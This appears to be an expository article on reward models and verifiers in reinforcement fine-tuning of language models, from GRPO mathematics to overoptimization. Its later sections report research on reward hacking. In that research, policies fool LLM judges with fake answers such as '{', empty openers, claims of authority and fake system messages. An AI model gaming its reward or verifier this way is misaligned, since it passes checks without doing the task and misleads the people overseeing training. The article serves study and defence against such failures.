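# Reward models for reasoning and domain values in reinforcement fine-tuning of language models

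## How a reward score trains a language model

In reinforcement fine-tuning, a language model answers many questions, a program or another model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Before this stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text, and then usually learns to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning). Reinforcement fine-tuning can train the model without example answers as long as there is a way to score the model's own, so it is useful wherever judging an answer is easier than producing one.

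Many of the terms used here come from reinforcement learning, the older field of training programs by trial and reward. The language model being trained is called the policy, and the score is called the reward. A reward model is any learned model whose score serves as the training signal, and a verifier is a program or model that decides whether an answer is correct or meets some criterion. Reward models entered language-model training around 2022, according to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025). At that time they were used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compared pairs of answers, a reward model learned to predict their choices, and the reward model's scores were used to train the policy. Later work on mathematics and programming often uses a program that checks the result.

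In every version, the designers want some quality, such as correct reasoning or sound medical advice, and the algorithm receives a score as a proxy for it. The policy learns only from this score during this stage, so the result depends heavily on whether the score still tracks the quality once the policy is trained to increase it.

### One training step

Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book, describes training as a loop of six stages. The trainer picks a batch of prompts, such as mathematics problems. The model being trained, called the policy, writes several complete answers to each prompt, choosing each token with some randomness so that the answers differ, and the system records the probability of every chosen token. A reward function scores each answer. The algorithm turns the scores into advantages, which measure how far each answer scored above or below a baseline.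 It then combines the advantages with the token probabilities into one quantity to optimise. Finally, it adjusts the model's weights slightly to raise the probability of tokens in above-baseline answers and lower it for tokens in the others. The updated policy writes the answers for the next batch.

The baseline is there because a bare score carries little information: 0.7 could be a fine result on a hard question or a poor one on an easy question. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind most early RLHF, trains a second network, the critic, to predict the score that the policy will probably earn on a prompt. The critic is usually about as large as the policy, and it can be wrong. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced a cheaper alternative, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which became popular with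 the company's later reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. GRPO has no critic. Its baseline is the average score of the answers to the same prompt, so the difficulty of the prompt cancels out. For a group of $G$ answers with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. With an outcome reward (a single score for the whole answer) every token of the answer gets the same advantage. When a correct solution contains a mistaken detour, the update makes the detour more likely too.

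The algorithm also limits how far one batch can move the policy. For each token, it divides the current probability by the probability when the policy wrote the answer, then multiplies this ratio by the advantage. Once the ratio has moved about 20% in the favoured direction, a clipping rule removes any gain from moving it further. This matters mainly when the trainer makes several updates on one batch, because the ratio is still 1 on the first update. *DeepSeekMath* made only one update per batch.

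### A group of eight answers

Suppose the policy writes eight answers to a problem and a rule checker (a verifier made of hand-written rules) gives 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. If one answer is correct, the mean reward is 0.125 and the sample standard deviation, which uses a divisor of seven, is 0.354. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation. The correct answer's advantage is 0.875 / 0.354, or about 2.47, and each wrong answer's is −0.35. If five answers are correct, the mean is 0.625, the standard deviation is 0.518, and each correct answer's advantage is only 0.72.

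| Correct answers out of eight | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.47 | −0.35 |
| 4 | 0.94 | −0.94 |
| 5 | 0.72 | −1.21 |
| 7 | 0.35 | −2.47 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

(Some authors divide by eight instead of seven, which raises every figure by about 7%.)

A correct answer earns a reward of 1 whether it is the only one in a group of eight or one of five, but it counts more than three times as much when it is the only one, purely because it is rarer. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that when $k$ of $G$ answers are correct, the update from one prompt is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$ times the difference between the average direction that favours the correct answers and the average direction that favours the wrong ones. For groups of eight, that factor is smaller with one correct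 answer (0.33) than with five (0.48). It peaks at 0.5 with an even split and is zero when the answers are all correct or all wrong.

A group of answers that are all correct or all incorrect gives no signal, because every reward equals the mean and so every advantage is zero. If the policy solves a prompt with probability $p$, this happens to a group of $G$ answers with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. At a solve rate of 5% and a group size of eight, that is about two groups in three. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured solve rates for the model Llama-3.1-8B, and found that 44% of prompts would give no signal at a group size of eight. Even with 64 answers per prompt, 17% would give none. In Verma's first run, the reward stayed at exactly zero for 156 steps, while the loss kept changing and made the run look active. *DAPO* (2025), a popular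 variant of GRPO, trains only on groups that contain both correct and incorrect answers, which requires generating more answers to find such groups.

The division by the standard deviation is contested. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identified it as a source of bias because it weights questions differently according to their difficulty, and many implementations now let users switch it off. Bay and Yearick calculated that, on Big-Math, the division raises the share of the total update from very easy and very hard prompts from 13.9% to 24.7% in the limit of large groups. With groups of eight, the share rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%, though this result comes from a simulation that used one adjustable number per prompt instead of a language model.

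### The KL penalty

Many recipes add a second term that charges the policy for moving away from a reference model, usually the policy as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the distance: it is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm of how much likelier each answer has become. In the classic RLHF form, the policy trains on

$$r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

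where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $\pi$ the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model, and $\beta$ sets the price. An answer that has become 100 times likelier than under the reference model loses 4.6$\beta$ of reward. (GRPO puts the penalty directly into the loss, which leaves the advantages alone.)

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, explains that the penalty tilts the reference model towards high-reward answers. The ideal solution multiplies the reference probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. An answer with zero probability under the reference model can never appear. For any other answer, how much the penalty restrains the model depends heavily on $\beta$. If two answers have rewards 1 and 0, the tilt multiplies the odds in favour of the first by 2.7 when $\beta$ is 1, and by about 72 billion when $\beta$ is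 0.04. So at small values of $\beta$ the penalty would hardly restrain an undeserving answer that reliably scores well. Real runs probably stay far from this ideal solution mostly because they stop early.

Practice has moved towards small coefficients for the reference-model penalty. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04, an example configuration for reasoning in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* uses 0.001, and *DAPO* omits the penalty. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) argues that a policy without any constraint often drifts into incoherent text, but that a fixed reference model also holds back improvement. *ARMOR* (2026) tested the penalty where it should help most, by resuming a run at the point where performance had begun to decline, and found that the penalty alone did not give stable improvement. The penalty discourages answers that are unlikely under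 the reference model, but it does not penalize the policy for abandoning valid ways of reasoning. At a coefficient of 1.0, it held back all changes indiscriminately.

When every response in a group gets the same reward, only the penalty still affects the update. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) collected 190 problems that a small model had either solved in all 512 attempts or failed in all 512. Training on these problems mostly kept the policy close to its reference and did little to improve its ability.

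### What the score covers and where it comes from

The training loop works the same way wherever the score comes from. Most reward designs can be sorted by what the score covers and what produces it. The score may cover the final answer, the steps of the reasoning, a list of criteria (as in rubric scoring), a preference between answers, or style. It may come from hand-written rules, a discriminative model that outputs a number directly, or a generative model that writes an assessment before its verdict. The combinations are roughly as follows.

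| The score covers | Rules | Discriminative model | Generative model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | Match with a reference answer, or software tests | Estimated probability that the answer is correct | Written comparison with the reference answer |
| Reasoning steps | Formal check of each step | Process reward model with a score per step | Written critique of each step |
| Criteria | Word limits, required format | A predicted rating per attribute | Verdict on each item of a rubric |
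| Preference | Rarely possible | Score fitted to human choices | Written argument for the better answer |
| Style | Length or keyword counts | Score fitted to ratings of tone | Verdict against a description of the style |

Designers often add several of these together. The Hugging Face configuration, for instance, sums a reward for accuracy and a reward for format.

Rules take little compute and are easy to inspect, but they need a known answer or an exact specification. Learned models work where neither exists. Discriminative models return a number without reasons. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) lists this as a weakness, along with poor performance on unfamiliar data. Liu and colleagues found that in some reasoning tasks, generative models usually judge better than discriminative ones built from the same base model, but take longer.

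### Fitting a reward model to human choices

Preference is the case where no reference answer exists at all, so the score has to come from people's choices. An annotator sees a prompt with two answers and marks the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking by paired comparison, links those choices to scores:

$$P(y_a \text{ preferred to } y_b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x, y_a) - r(x, y_b))}}$$

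If two answers have equal scores, the annotator is equally likely to pick either. A lead of one point means a 73% chance that the annotator picks the higher-scoring answer, and a lead of two points means 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the negative logarithm of their probabilities over all pairs. A pair that the model ranks correctly by one point adds 0.31 to the loss, and a pair that it ranks wrongly by one point adds 1.31, so the model learns mostly from the pairs it ranks wrongly.

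Only differences between scores enter the formula. Adding five points to every answer's score changes no prediction, so the scale has no fixed zero and no score that means "good enough". GRPO works well with such scores because subtracting the group mean removes any constant, and *DeepSeekMath* notes that this relative baseline suits scores learned from comparisons. A more serious limitation is that the data constrain the reward model only on answers like those in the training pairs. Its scores for other answers are extrapolations.

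### Overoptimization

RLHF practitioners had often seen training go wrong through such extrapolation, but measuring the damage would have required a very large number of human judgements. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), whose results are the source of much of the present worry about proxy rewards, replaced the human annotators with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked the scores from both the proxy and the gold model. They did this with PPO and with best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

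The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score climbed with it, levelled off and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two formulas fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants ($\beta$ is unrelated to the KL coefficient). Roughly, $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ the later loss. In the best-of-$n$ case, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha / 2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The team fixed the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n$ = 1,000, then confirmed that it correctly predicted the results at $n$ = 60,000.

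Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so their gold scores peaked later and higher. More comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. A larger policy did not overoptimize faster. Recipes include the KL penalty partly to prevent overoptimization, but it did no better than stopping the run early. At a given distance from the starting policy, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. The authors warn that this last result may depend on their settings.

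Gao and colleagues considered several forms of Goodhart's law ("When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...") to explain why the gold score falls instead of levelling off. If the proxy were the gold score plus independent random noise, selecting for a high proxy score would partly select for lucky noise. With equal variance in the two parts, half of any apparent gain would be real, so under those assumptions the gold score would never fall. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline to answers outside the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training pairs, a proxy can learn that longer is always better, and optimisation then lengthens answers past the point where this holds.

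*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found similar curves for methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It fitted the same formula, using GPT-4's judgements as the gold score. Gao and colleagues had not determined how the achievable gain depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived that the gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the permitted KL divergence. The permitted divergence should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data. Extra data also increases the gain slowly, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 40%.

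With a 70-billion-parameter gold model, their formula explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score for the smallest proxy. Plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the peak score's slow growth with $M$ is more certain than the exact shape of the curve. These experiments selected and reweighted answers from a fixed model without training a policy.

In both studies of gold models, the gold score is correct by definition, so neither study could detect a gap between what annotators mark as better and what people want. Gao and colleagues also expected their laws to break down once policies became capable enough to actively manipulate the proxy. This caution applies more strongly to today's models than to the GPT-3 models in their experiments.

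### Four ways for a reward to fail

Training can go wrong when the reward model scores outputs unlike those it was trained on. Other problems need different remedies, and a single run can have several at once.

The simplest problem is that the verifier makes mistakes. A checker that compares text character by character will reject "1/2" when the reference answer is "0.5" (a false negative), and a lenient one may accept a wrong answer (a false positive). GRPO can magnify these mistakes. When the policy cannot solve a problem, eight wrong answers should produce no update. A single false positive instead produces a strong update toward a wrong answer, because that answer gets an advantage of 2.47, the largest that a group of eight with 0/1 rewards can give. Similarly, if the checker rejects one correct answer and passes the other seven, the rejected answer gets −2.47. The remedy is a more accurate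 checker.

An accurate reward score can still reward the wrong behaviour if it omits something that matters, and fixing this requires changing what the score covers. A reward for final answers, for example, doesn't check the reasoning. Pan and colleagues note that language models can reach correct answers through incorrect reasoning, and a checker that accepts those answers is working as specified. Human feedback has the same weakness, since annotators can reward only what they see. In an early experiment that Gao and colleagues cite, a robotic hand trained on human judgements learned to look as if it were grasping a ball without doing so.

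A reward model can also misjudge answers unlike its training data, which is the failure behind Gao's falling curves. Unlike ordinary error, this gets worse with training, because the policy gradually moves towards answers that no annotator compared. A reward model can therefore do well on a test set of familiar answers and still misjudge the policy's later ones. Liu and colleagues found that accuracy on fixed tests may be a poor guide to how a reward model performs in use. One response is to keep the reward model up to date. *DeepSeekMath* describes an iterative version of GRPO that retrains the reward model on the policy's recent answers, mixed with 10% of older data.

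Finally, rewarded behaviour can spread beyond the conditions in which it was rewarded. The same weights produce the answers to every prompt, so an update on one kind of question can change the answers to others. This is often welcome. The reinforcement stage of *DeepSeekMath* used only questions related to two mathematics collections, GSM8K and MATH, yet accuracy on MGSM-zh, a Chinese-language test, rose from 73.2% to 79.6%. Mannerisms and bad habits can spread the same way. This may happen even when the reward is accurate and complete for every answer it scores, and the training curves will look normal because the problem appears on prompts where no reward applied. Detecting it requires testing on prompts well outside the training set.

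## Checking final answers in mathematics

When a mathematics problem has a short answer, a program can compute the reward by comparing the policy's answer with a reference answer. Developers of most open reasoning models now train on such comparisons, but they are less reliable than they seem. Replacing the program with a language model, the obvious fix, can make training fail completely.

### Why rules replaced learned reward models

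The usual name for this method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for the later stages of language-model training. The recipe keeps the objective of RLHF, including the KL penalty, but replaces the learned reward model with a function that returns 10 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Half of its roughly 30,000 training prompts came from GSM8K and MATH. For these, a program extracted the final answer and checked whether it exactly matched the reference. The other half constrained the form of the response, and each type of constraint had its own checking function.

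The team had reasons to distrust learned reward models. A reward model that does well on benchmarks does not necessarily train a better policy, so the only real test is a training run, which takes a lot of compute. They also tried adding a general reward model's scores to the answer check, but the answer check alone worked better, apparently because the extra scores mainly added noise. This comparison used only GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems, so it is weak evidence about harder mathematics. The reward model was still useful for PPO, which worked best when its critic started from the reward model's weights.

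Using rules to check answers did not end overoptimization either. When the team weakened the KL penalty, the policy moved further from its starting point and its average score across all benchmarks usually fell. The rule still graded the mathematics correctly, but it covered only part of what the team wanted from the model.

DeepSeek-R1 then made the approach popular by combining rule-based rewards with GRPO. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports that DeepSeek-R1's developers chose rules because they resist reward hacking. The survey considers that choice sound but disputes the common assumption that a rule checker's verdicts are correct.

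### What rule checkers miss

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured how often rule-based checkers misjudge answers in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. They collected 8,000 model answers to problems from four popular training datasets and had GPT-4o label each one right or wrong. On a sample of 1,000 answers, GPT-4o's labels agreed almost perfectly with those of two human annotators. The researchers then ran three widely used rule-based checkers on the answers from the strongest model, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model.

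Precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, was at least 99% for all three checkers. Recall, the share of correct answers that the checker accepts, was lower:

| Recall of rule checker (%) | Math | DeepscaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 92 | 86 | 89 | 78 | 86 |
| Qwen-Math | 95 | 94 | 94 | 86 | 92 |
| Hugging Face | 95 | 94 | 95 | 88 | 93 |

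The paper's headline figure of 86% matches the average for the Verl checker, which mostly compares text. The other two checkers interpret mathematical notation and miss about half as many correct answers, but they still fail on some simple cases. In one, the reference was $C_n^4$ and the policy gave the equivalent $n(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)/24$. In another, the reference was $\pi/4$ and the policy answered 45°, which is the same angle, but matching the two requires taking into account that the question is about an angle.

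Recall also falls as policies get stronger. The Hugging Face checker accepted an average of 92% of the correct answers from two long-reasoning models, and a higher share from weaker models. Huang and colleagues explain that stronger models solve harder problems, whose answers are harder to match. A checker that is good enough at the start of training may therefore miss more correct answers as the policy improves. Recall was much lower outside mathematics, between 35% and 58% for the three checkers on a collection of general science questions.

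The share of correct answers a checker accepts depends on its settings as well as its software. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit in which four configurations of common checkers accepted from 54% to 95% of the same rewritten reference answers, all mathematically identical to the originals. One configuration also made a rare error in the other direction, accepting answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or larger.

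A policy can learn to avoid false negatives that depend on format. The survey mentions a harmless example, in which policies learned to put their answers in the box the checker looks for. In a controlled experiment with a checker that rejected answers in English, the policy switched to Chinese.

### Consulting a model after a rejection

Rule checkers are almost always right when they accept an answer, so only their rejections need a second check. Huang and colleagues built a hybrid verifier on this principle. The Hugging Face checker runs on every answer first, and a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, checks only the answers it rejects. On its own, the small model is a poor verifier that overthinks easy cases and has a recall of only about 76%. In the hybrid, the rule checker accepts most of those easy cases before they reach the model, and the hybrid has a recall of about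 96% and a precision of about 98%.

They then used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B, a base model without supervised fine-tuning, on DeepscaleR. Its average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 41.0% to 55.0% with the rule checker alone and to 57.3% with the hybrid. The hybrid took about a quarter more training time, and the gap in accuracy remained after further training.

These figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, with apparently one run per verifier, so some of the 2.3 points may be luck. The hybrid also beat the rule checker on two other collections, where it used General-Verifier, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to check answers. The scores were 60.6% to 58.7% on Skywork-OR1 and 45.0% to 41.4% on the science collection, where the rule checker missed over half of the correct answers.

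However, the hybrid accepts any answer that either the rule checker or the model accepts. When the rule checker rejects a nonsense answer, the answer still goes to the model, so the rule checker provides no protection against answers that the model wrongly accepts.

### A more accurate verifier that failed in training

A small verifier trained for the task should help more than an untrained one. Huang and colleagues had the same 1.5-billion-parameter model write judgements of sample answers, kept those that agreed with GPT-4o, and fine-tuned the model on about 20,000 of them. On the hard cases that the rule checker had rejected, precision rose from 68% to 73% and recall from 49% to 62%.

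At each checkpoint during reinforcement learning, the verifier's rewards on 1,000 training questions were compared with GPT-4o's. The two agreed closely for about 450 steps. Then the verifier's reward rose sharply, GPT-4o's fell steeply, and the policy's accuracy collapsed. The best checkpoint reached 55.6%, only slightly above the 55.0% achieved with the rule checker. On Skywork-OR1, the best checkpoint reached 55.5%, against 58.7% with the rule checker. On the science questions, it finished slightly below the untrained policy.

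The policy had learned to exploit the verifier by answering with a single symbol, such as "{", or a long string of random characters. In one logged case, the reference answer was 0.3 and the policy answered "{". The verifier filled in the missing part from the reference answer and treated "{" as the set {0.3}. Its written reasoning then equated a set containing one number with that number, and it accepted the answer.

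The team then tested many verifiers directly on 471 problems with 13 types of fake answer, including symbols, gibberish, bare claims of correctness and planted verdicts. The table shows how often the verifiers accepted a fake answer.

| Verifier | Fake answers accepted, average over 13 types (%) |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, untrained | 12.3 |
| The same model, fine-tuned | 18.8 |
| General-Verifier | 7.7 |
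| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 12.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.2 |
| xVerify-3B | 0.4 |
| xVerify-0.5B | 0.1 |

The small verifier was easier to fool after fine-tuning, but fine-tuning may not be the cause, because the prompts also differed. The fine-tuned version's prompt included the question, while the untrained version's contained only the two answers. Other experiments suggest that including the question can matter a great deal.

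The xVerify models are discriminative verifiers, which return "correct" or "incorrect" without written reasoning. When the larger one was the model in the hybrid, its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's for all 550 steps. The policy's accuracy on AIME 2024, a hard competition, ended at 21.7%, slightly above the 20.4% reached with the untrained reasoning model. Huang and colleagues suggest that discriminative verifiers are robust because they have no intermediate reasoning for a fake answer to steer, and that training on a two-way choice may also teach a model to ignore superficial features. They did not test either explanation separately.

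### Empty openers

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a similar problem when one of their training runs collapsed. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged its answers against reference answers. During training, the answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and the KL divergence surged. When the researchers then gave the policy 5,000 new questions, its whole answer was "Thought Process:" in 94.26% of cases and "Let's solve this problem step by step." in another 3%. The judge marked about 90% of these empty answers as correct.

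The run used REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm than GRPO, so the failure is not specific to GRPO. It also had a KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01. At that price, an answer that has become a million times likelier loses only about 0.14 of reward, against the 1 that it earns by fooling the judge. (The run also rescaled its rewards, so this comparison is rough.)

The team then gave ten empty answers to a range of judges, on problems from five collections. The answers were a blank space, three punctuation marks, two opening phrases, and the word "Solution" in four languages.

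| Judge | Empty answers accepted, average (%) | Worst case (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6 | 95.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6 | 31.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4 | 57.7 |
| General-Verifier | 9.7 | 87.0 |
| GPT-o1 | 6.0 | 37.3 |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1 | 11.5 |

These judges are all old by now. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, audited two open models released in 2026. Qwen3.6-35B accepted a lone "{" as a correct answer on 84.7% of problems, but "Thought process:" on only 3.2%. Qwen3.8-27B accepted no fake answer on more than 1.5% of problems. So newer judges are not reliably safe, and a judge that rejects nearly every fake answer can still accept a particular one on most problems.

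Larger judges can be easier to fool. Within the Qwen2.5 family, Zhao and colleagues found that models with 7 to 14 billion parameters best combined accuracy with resistance to empty answers, while the 32- and 72-billion-parameter models accepted more empty answers. They suspect that a large judge tends to solve the problem itself, compare its own solution, rather than the policy's answer, with the reference, and accept the answer because the two solutions match.

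An experiment supports this explanation. When the researchers removed the question from the prompt, leaving only the policy's answer and the reference, the share of empty answers that Qwen2.5-72B accepted fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. Differences in the prompts probably explain much of the apparent conflict between the two papers. Huang and colleagues found the same judge hard to fool, but their prompt for untrained judges left out the question and told the judge to reject nonsense.

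Zhao and colleagues' results also complicate the idea that written reasoning is what makes a verifier vulnerable. Their general-purpose judges answered only YES or NO, and several accepted most of the empty answers. Asking for reasoning and taking a majority vote over five attempts lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average acceptance rate from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 12.6% to 40.4%. The most robust verifiers in the two tables above, xVerify and Multi-sub RM, give a direct verdict but were also trained on answers labelled right or wrong. That training probably matters at least as much as the lack of written reasoning.

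### Predicting which flaw a policy will find

Finding a verifier's flaws does not show which ones a policy will exploit in training. The untrained 1.5-billion-parameter verifier failed many of Huang and colleagues' tests, yet the policy did not exploit it. They guessed that their policy was too weak to find the flaws. Lyu and colleagues developed a way to predict such exploitation before training.

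GRPO can reinforce a fake answer only if the policy writes it and the judge accepts it. Suppose that the policy writes a certain pattern in a share $\hat{p}$ of its answers (its propensity), and that the judge accepts the pattern with probability FPR (the false-positive rate). With $N$ answers per training step, the pattern's exposure is

$$\text{exposure} = N \cdot \hat{p} \cdot \text{FPR}$$

This is the expected number of rewarded copies per step at the start of training. The hypothesis was that a policy first exploits the pattern with the highest exposure.

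This was hard to test mainly because the policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, almost never wrote fake answers. The researchers looked for the 13 types from Huang and colleagues and, as a 14th pattern, openers such as "Thought process:". Only 19 of 174,760 sampled answers matched any of these patterns. Even with a judge that accepted all 19, the exposure would be below 0.03, far too low to have any effect in a short run.

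They therefore planted the patterns before reinforcement learning by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by fake ones. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They randomly divided the patterns into three groups and rotated the percentages across three versions of the policy, so that every pattern appeared once at each percentage. This made propensity independent of the false-positive rate. In ordinary training the two may be correlated, for example if judges accept formats that policies tend to use. They then sampled 4,000 answers from each version on each set of problems to measure the actual propensities, and recorded every exposure before reinforcement learning began.

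Of the 36 main runs, 24 covered every combination of four judges, two difficulty levels and three versions of the policy. Another nine tested three further judges on hard problems only, and three control runs used policies without planted patterns. Each run lasted 300 steps, with eight answers to each of 32 problems per step. The judge's verdict was the only reward, and a rule checker tracked true accuracy without affecting training. A pattern counted as exploited once its share of wrong but accepted answers had risen by at least five percentage points in two evaluations in a row.

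The policy exploited the judge in 12 runs. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure, which is the product of false-positive rate and propensity. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in six runs, the highest propensity in two, and neither in five. None of the control runs showed any exploitation.

Exposure had a smaller advantage over the other measures in predicting whether the policy would exploit a pattern at all. In the 24 core runs, a randomly chosen exploited pattern had a higher exposure than a randomly chosen unexploited one 97.4% of the time. The false-positive rate alone predicted exploitation nearly as well, at 93.7%. The judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did worse than chance, at 37.9%, although this is based on only four judges.

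Exposure also explains Huang and colleagues' puzzle. Their fine-tuned verifier accepts "{" on 63% of problems, and the untrained one on 13%. On hard problems, the same starting policies came to exploit the fine-tuned verifier in all three runs, but the untrained one in only one run, where exposure happened to be high enough. Huang and colleagues' own run needed no planted patterns, perhaps because it was so much larger that even a very rare pattern had many chances to appear. It generated 8,192 answers per step, or about 3.7 million before the hacking began, compared with 76,800 in an entire run by Lyu and colleagues.

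Exploitation also started earlier when exposure was higher. On the fitted curve, it starts at about step 138 for an exposure of 2 and about step 68 for an exposure of 4. This would make sense if a pattern needs a roughly fixed number of rewards before exploitation starts. The winning patterns had received between 234 and 804 rewards.

Fake answers made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in the main runs, a share one could object to. Six further runs planted only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. These patterns were chosen so that exposure disagreed with one of its two factors. The table shows one run from each of the three settings.

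| Judge | Planted pattern | Propensity (%) | False-positive rate (%) | Exposure | Exploited first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim of authority | 2.13 | 61 | 3.33 | Yes, step 60 |
| | Claim that a proof exists | 0.59 | 90 | 1.35 | No |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "{" | 2.46 | 69 | 4.33 | Yes, step 40 |
| | "Thought process:" | 0.66 | 86 | 1.46 | No |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim that a proof exists | 1.40 | 90 | 3.23 | Yes, step 60 |
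| | Fake system message | 1.87 | 30 | 1.43 | No |

Exposure correctly predicted the first exploited pattern in all six runs, and each exploit began within the predicted window. It does not predict what happens next, and in three of the four runs from the first two settings, the other pattern later took over. Once most responses in a group use one exploit, the average reward approaches that exploit's acceptance rate, so only a pattern that the judge accepts even more often can still become more common. The false-positive rate therefore matters more as hacking proceeds.

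### Why exploitation needed hard problems

Exploitation occurred in 12 runs, all on hard problems, which the starting policy solved once or twice in eight attempts. It did not occur on easy problems, which the policy solved five to seven times in eight, even for patterns with exposures as high as 9.4. The difference comes from the GRPO advantage, which is larger for an accepted answer when the judge accepts few others in its group. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about 21% of answers to hard problems and about 64% of answers to easy ones, so an accepted fake answer received an advantage of about 1.8 on a hard problem and 0.7 on an easy one.

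This is only part of the reason, since a smaller advantage would merely slow exploitation down. A fake answer that the judge rejects also gets a negative advantage, and the balance between the two depends on how the pattern compares with the policy's ordinary answers. If the judge accepts a share $q$ of all answers, a pattern's average advantage is proportional to

$$\frac{\text{FPR} - q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

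For a pattern that the judge accepts 61% of the time, the expression is about 0.98 on hard problems, so training strongly favours the pattern. On easy problems it is about −0.06, because honest answers succeed slightly more often than the pattern does. When Lyu and colleagues replaced the false-positive rate in the exposure score with this expression, the score separated exploited from unexploited patterns even better (99.3%), mainly because it correctly ranked the easy-problem patterns lower. This was a secondary analysis, and the hard and easy problems came from different mixtures of sources, so difficulty may not be the only cause of the gap.

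The study planted the flaws, which is its biggest limitation. It shows that exposure predicts which flaw the policy ends up exploiting once several are within reach, but not how a flaw comes within reach. It used a single 1.5-billion-parameter policy, problems with whole-number answers, and 14 patterns that the researchers already knew about. A more capable policy might find others. The 12 successes came from only three starting policies, so they are not fully independent. Counting each starting policy once and including the six smaller runs, exposure predicted the exploited flaw in all nine cases, and the false-positive rate did so in two.

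### Remedies and what they leave open

Blocking each flaw as it appears helps little. Lyu and colleagues repeated four of their runs with a rule that blocked one pattern. In two of them, the rule blocked the pattern the policy had exploited before, and the policy found another only 10 and 20 steps later than it had found the first. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern the policy would exploit in three of the four runs. Auditing exposure takes little compute, since 4,000 samples are about 5% of one run, but it is more useful for deciding whether a judge is safe to use than for choosing which flaw to fix.

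Removing the question from the judge's prompt takes no extra work and is effective in mathematics, but it helps much less elsewhere. On a set of general reasoning questions, Zhao and colleagues found that it reduced the share of empty answers Qwen2.5-72B accepted only from 62.3% to 50.1%. The judge also cannot mark answers to many such questions without seeing the question.

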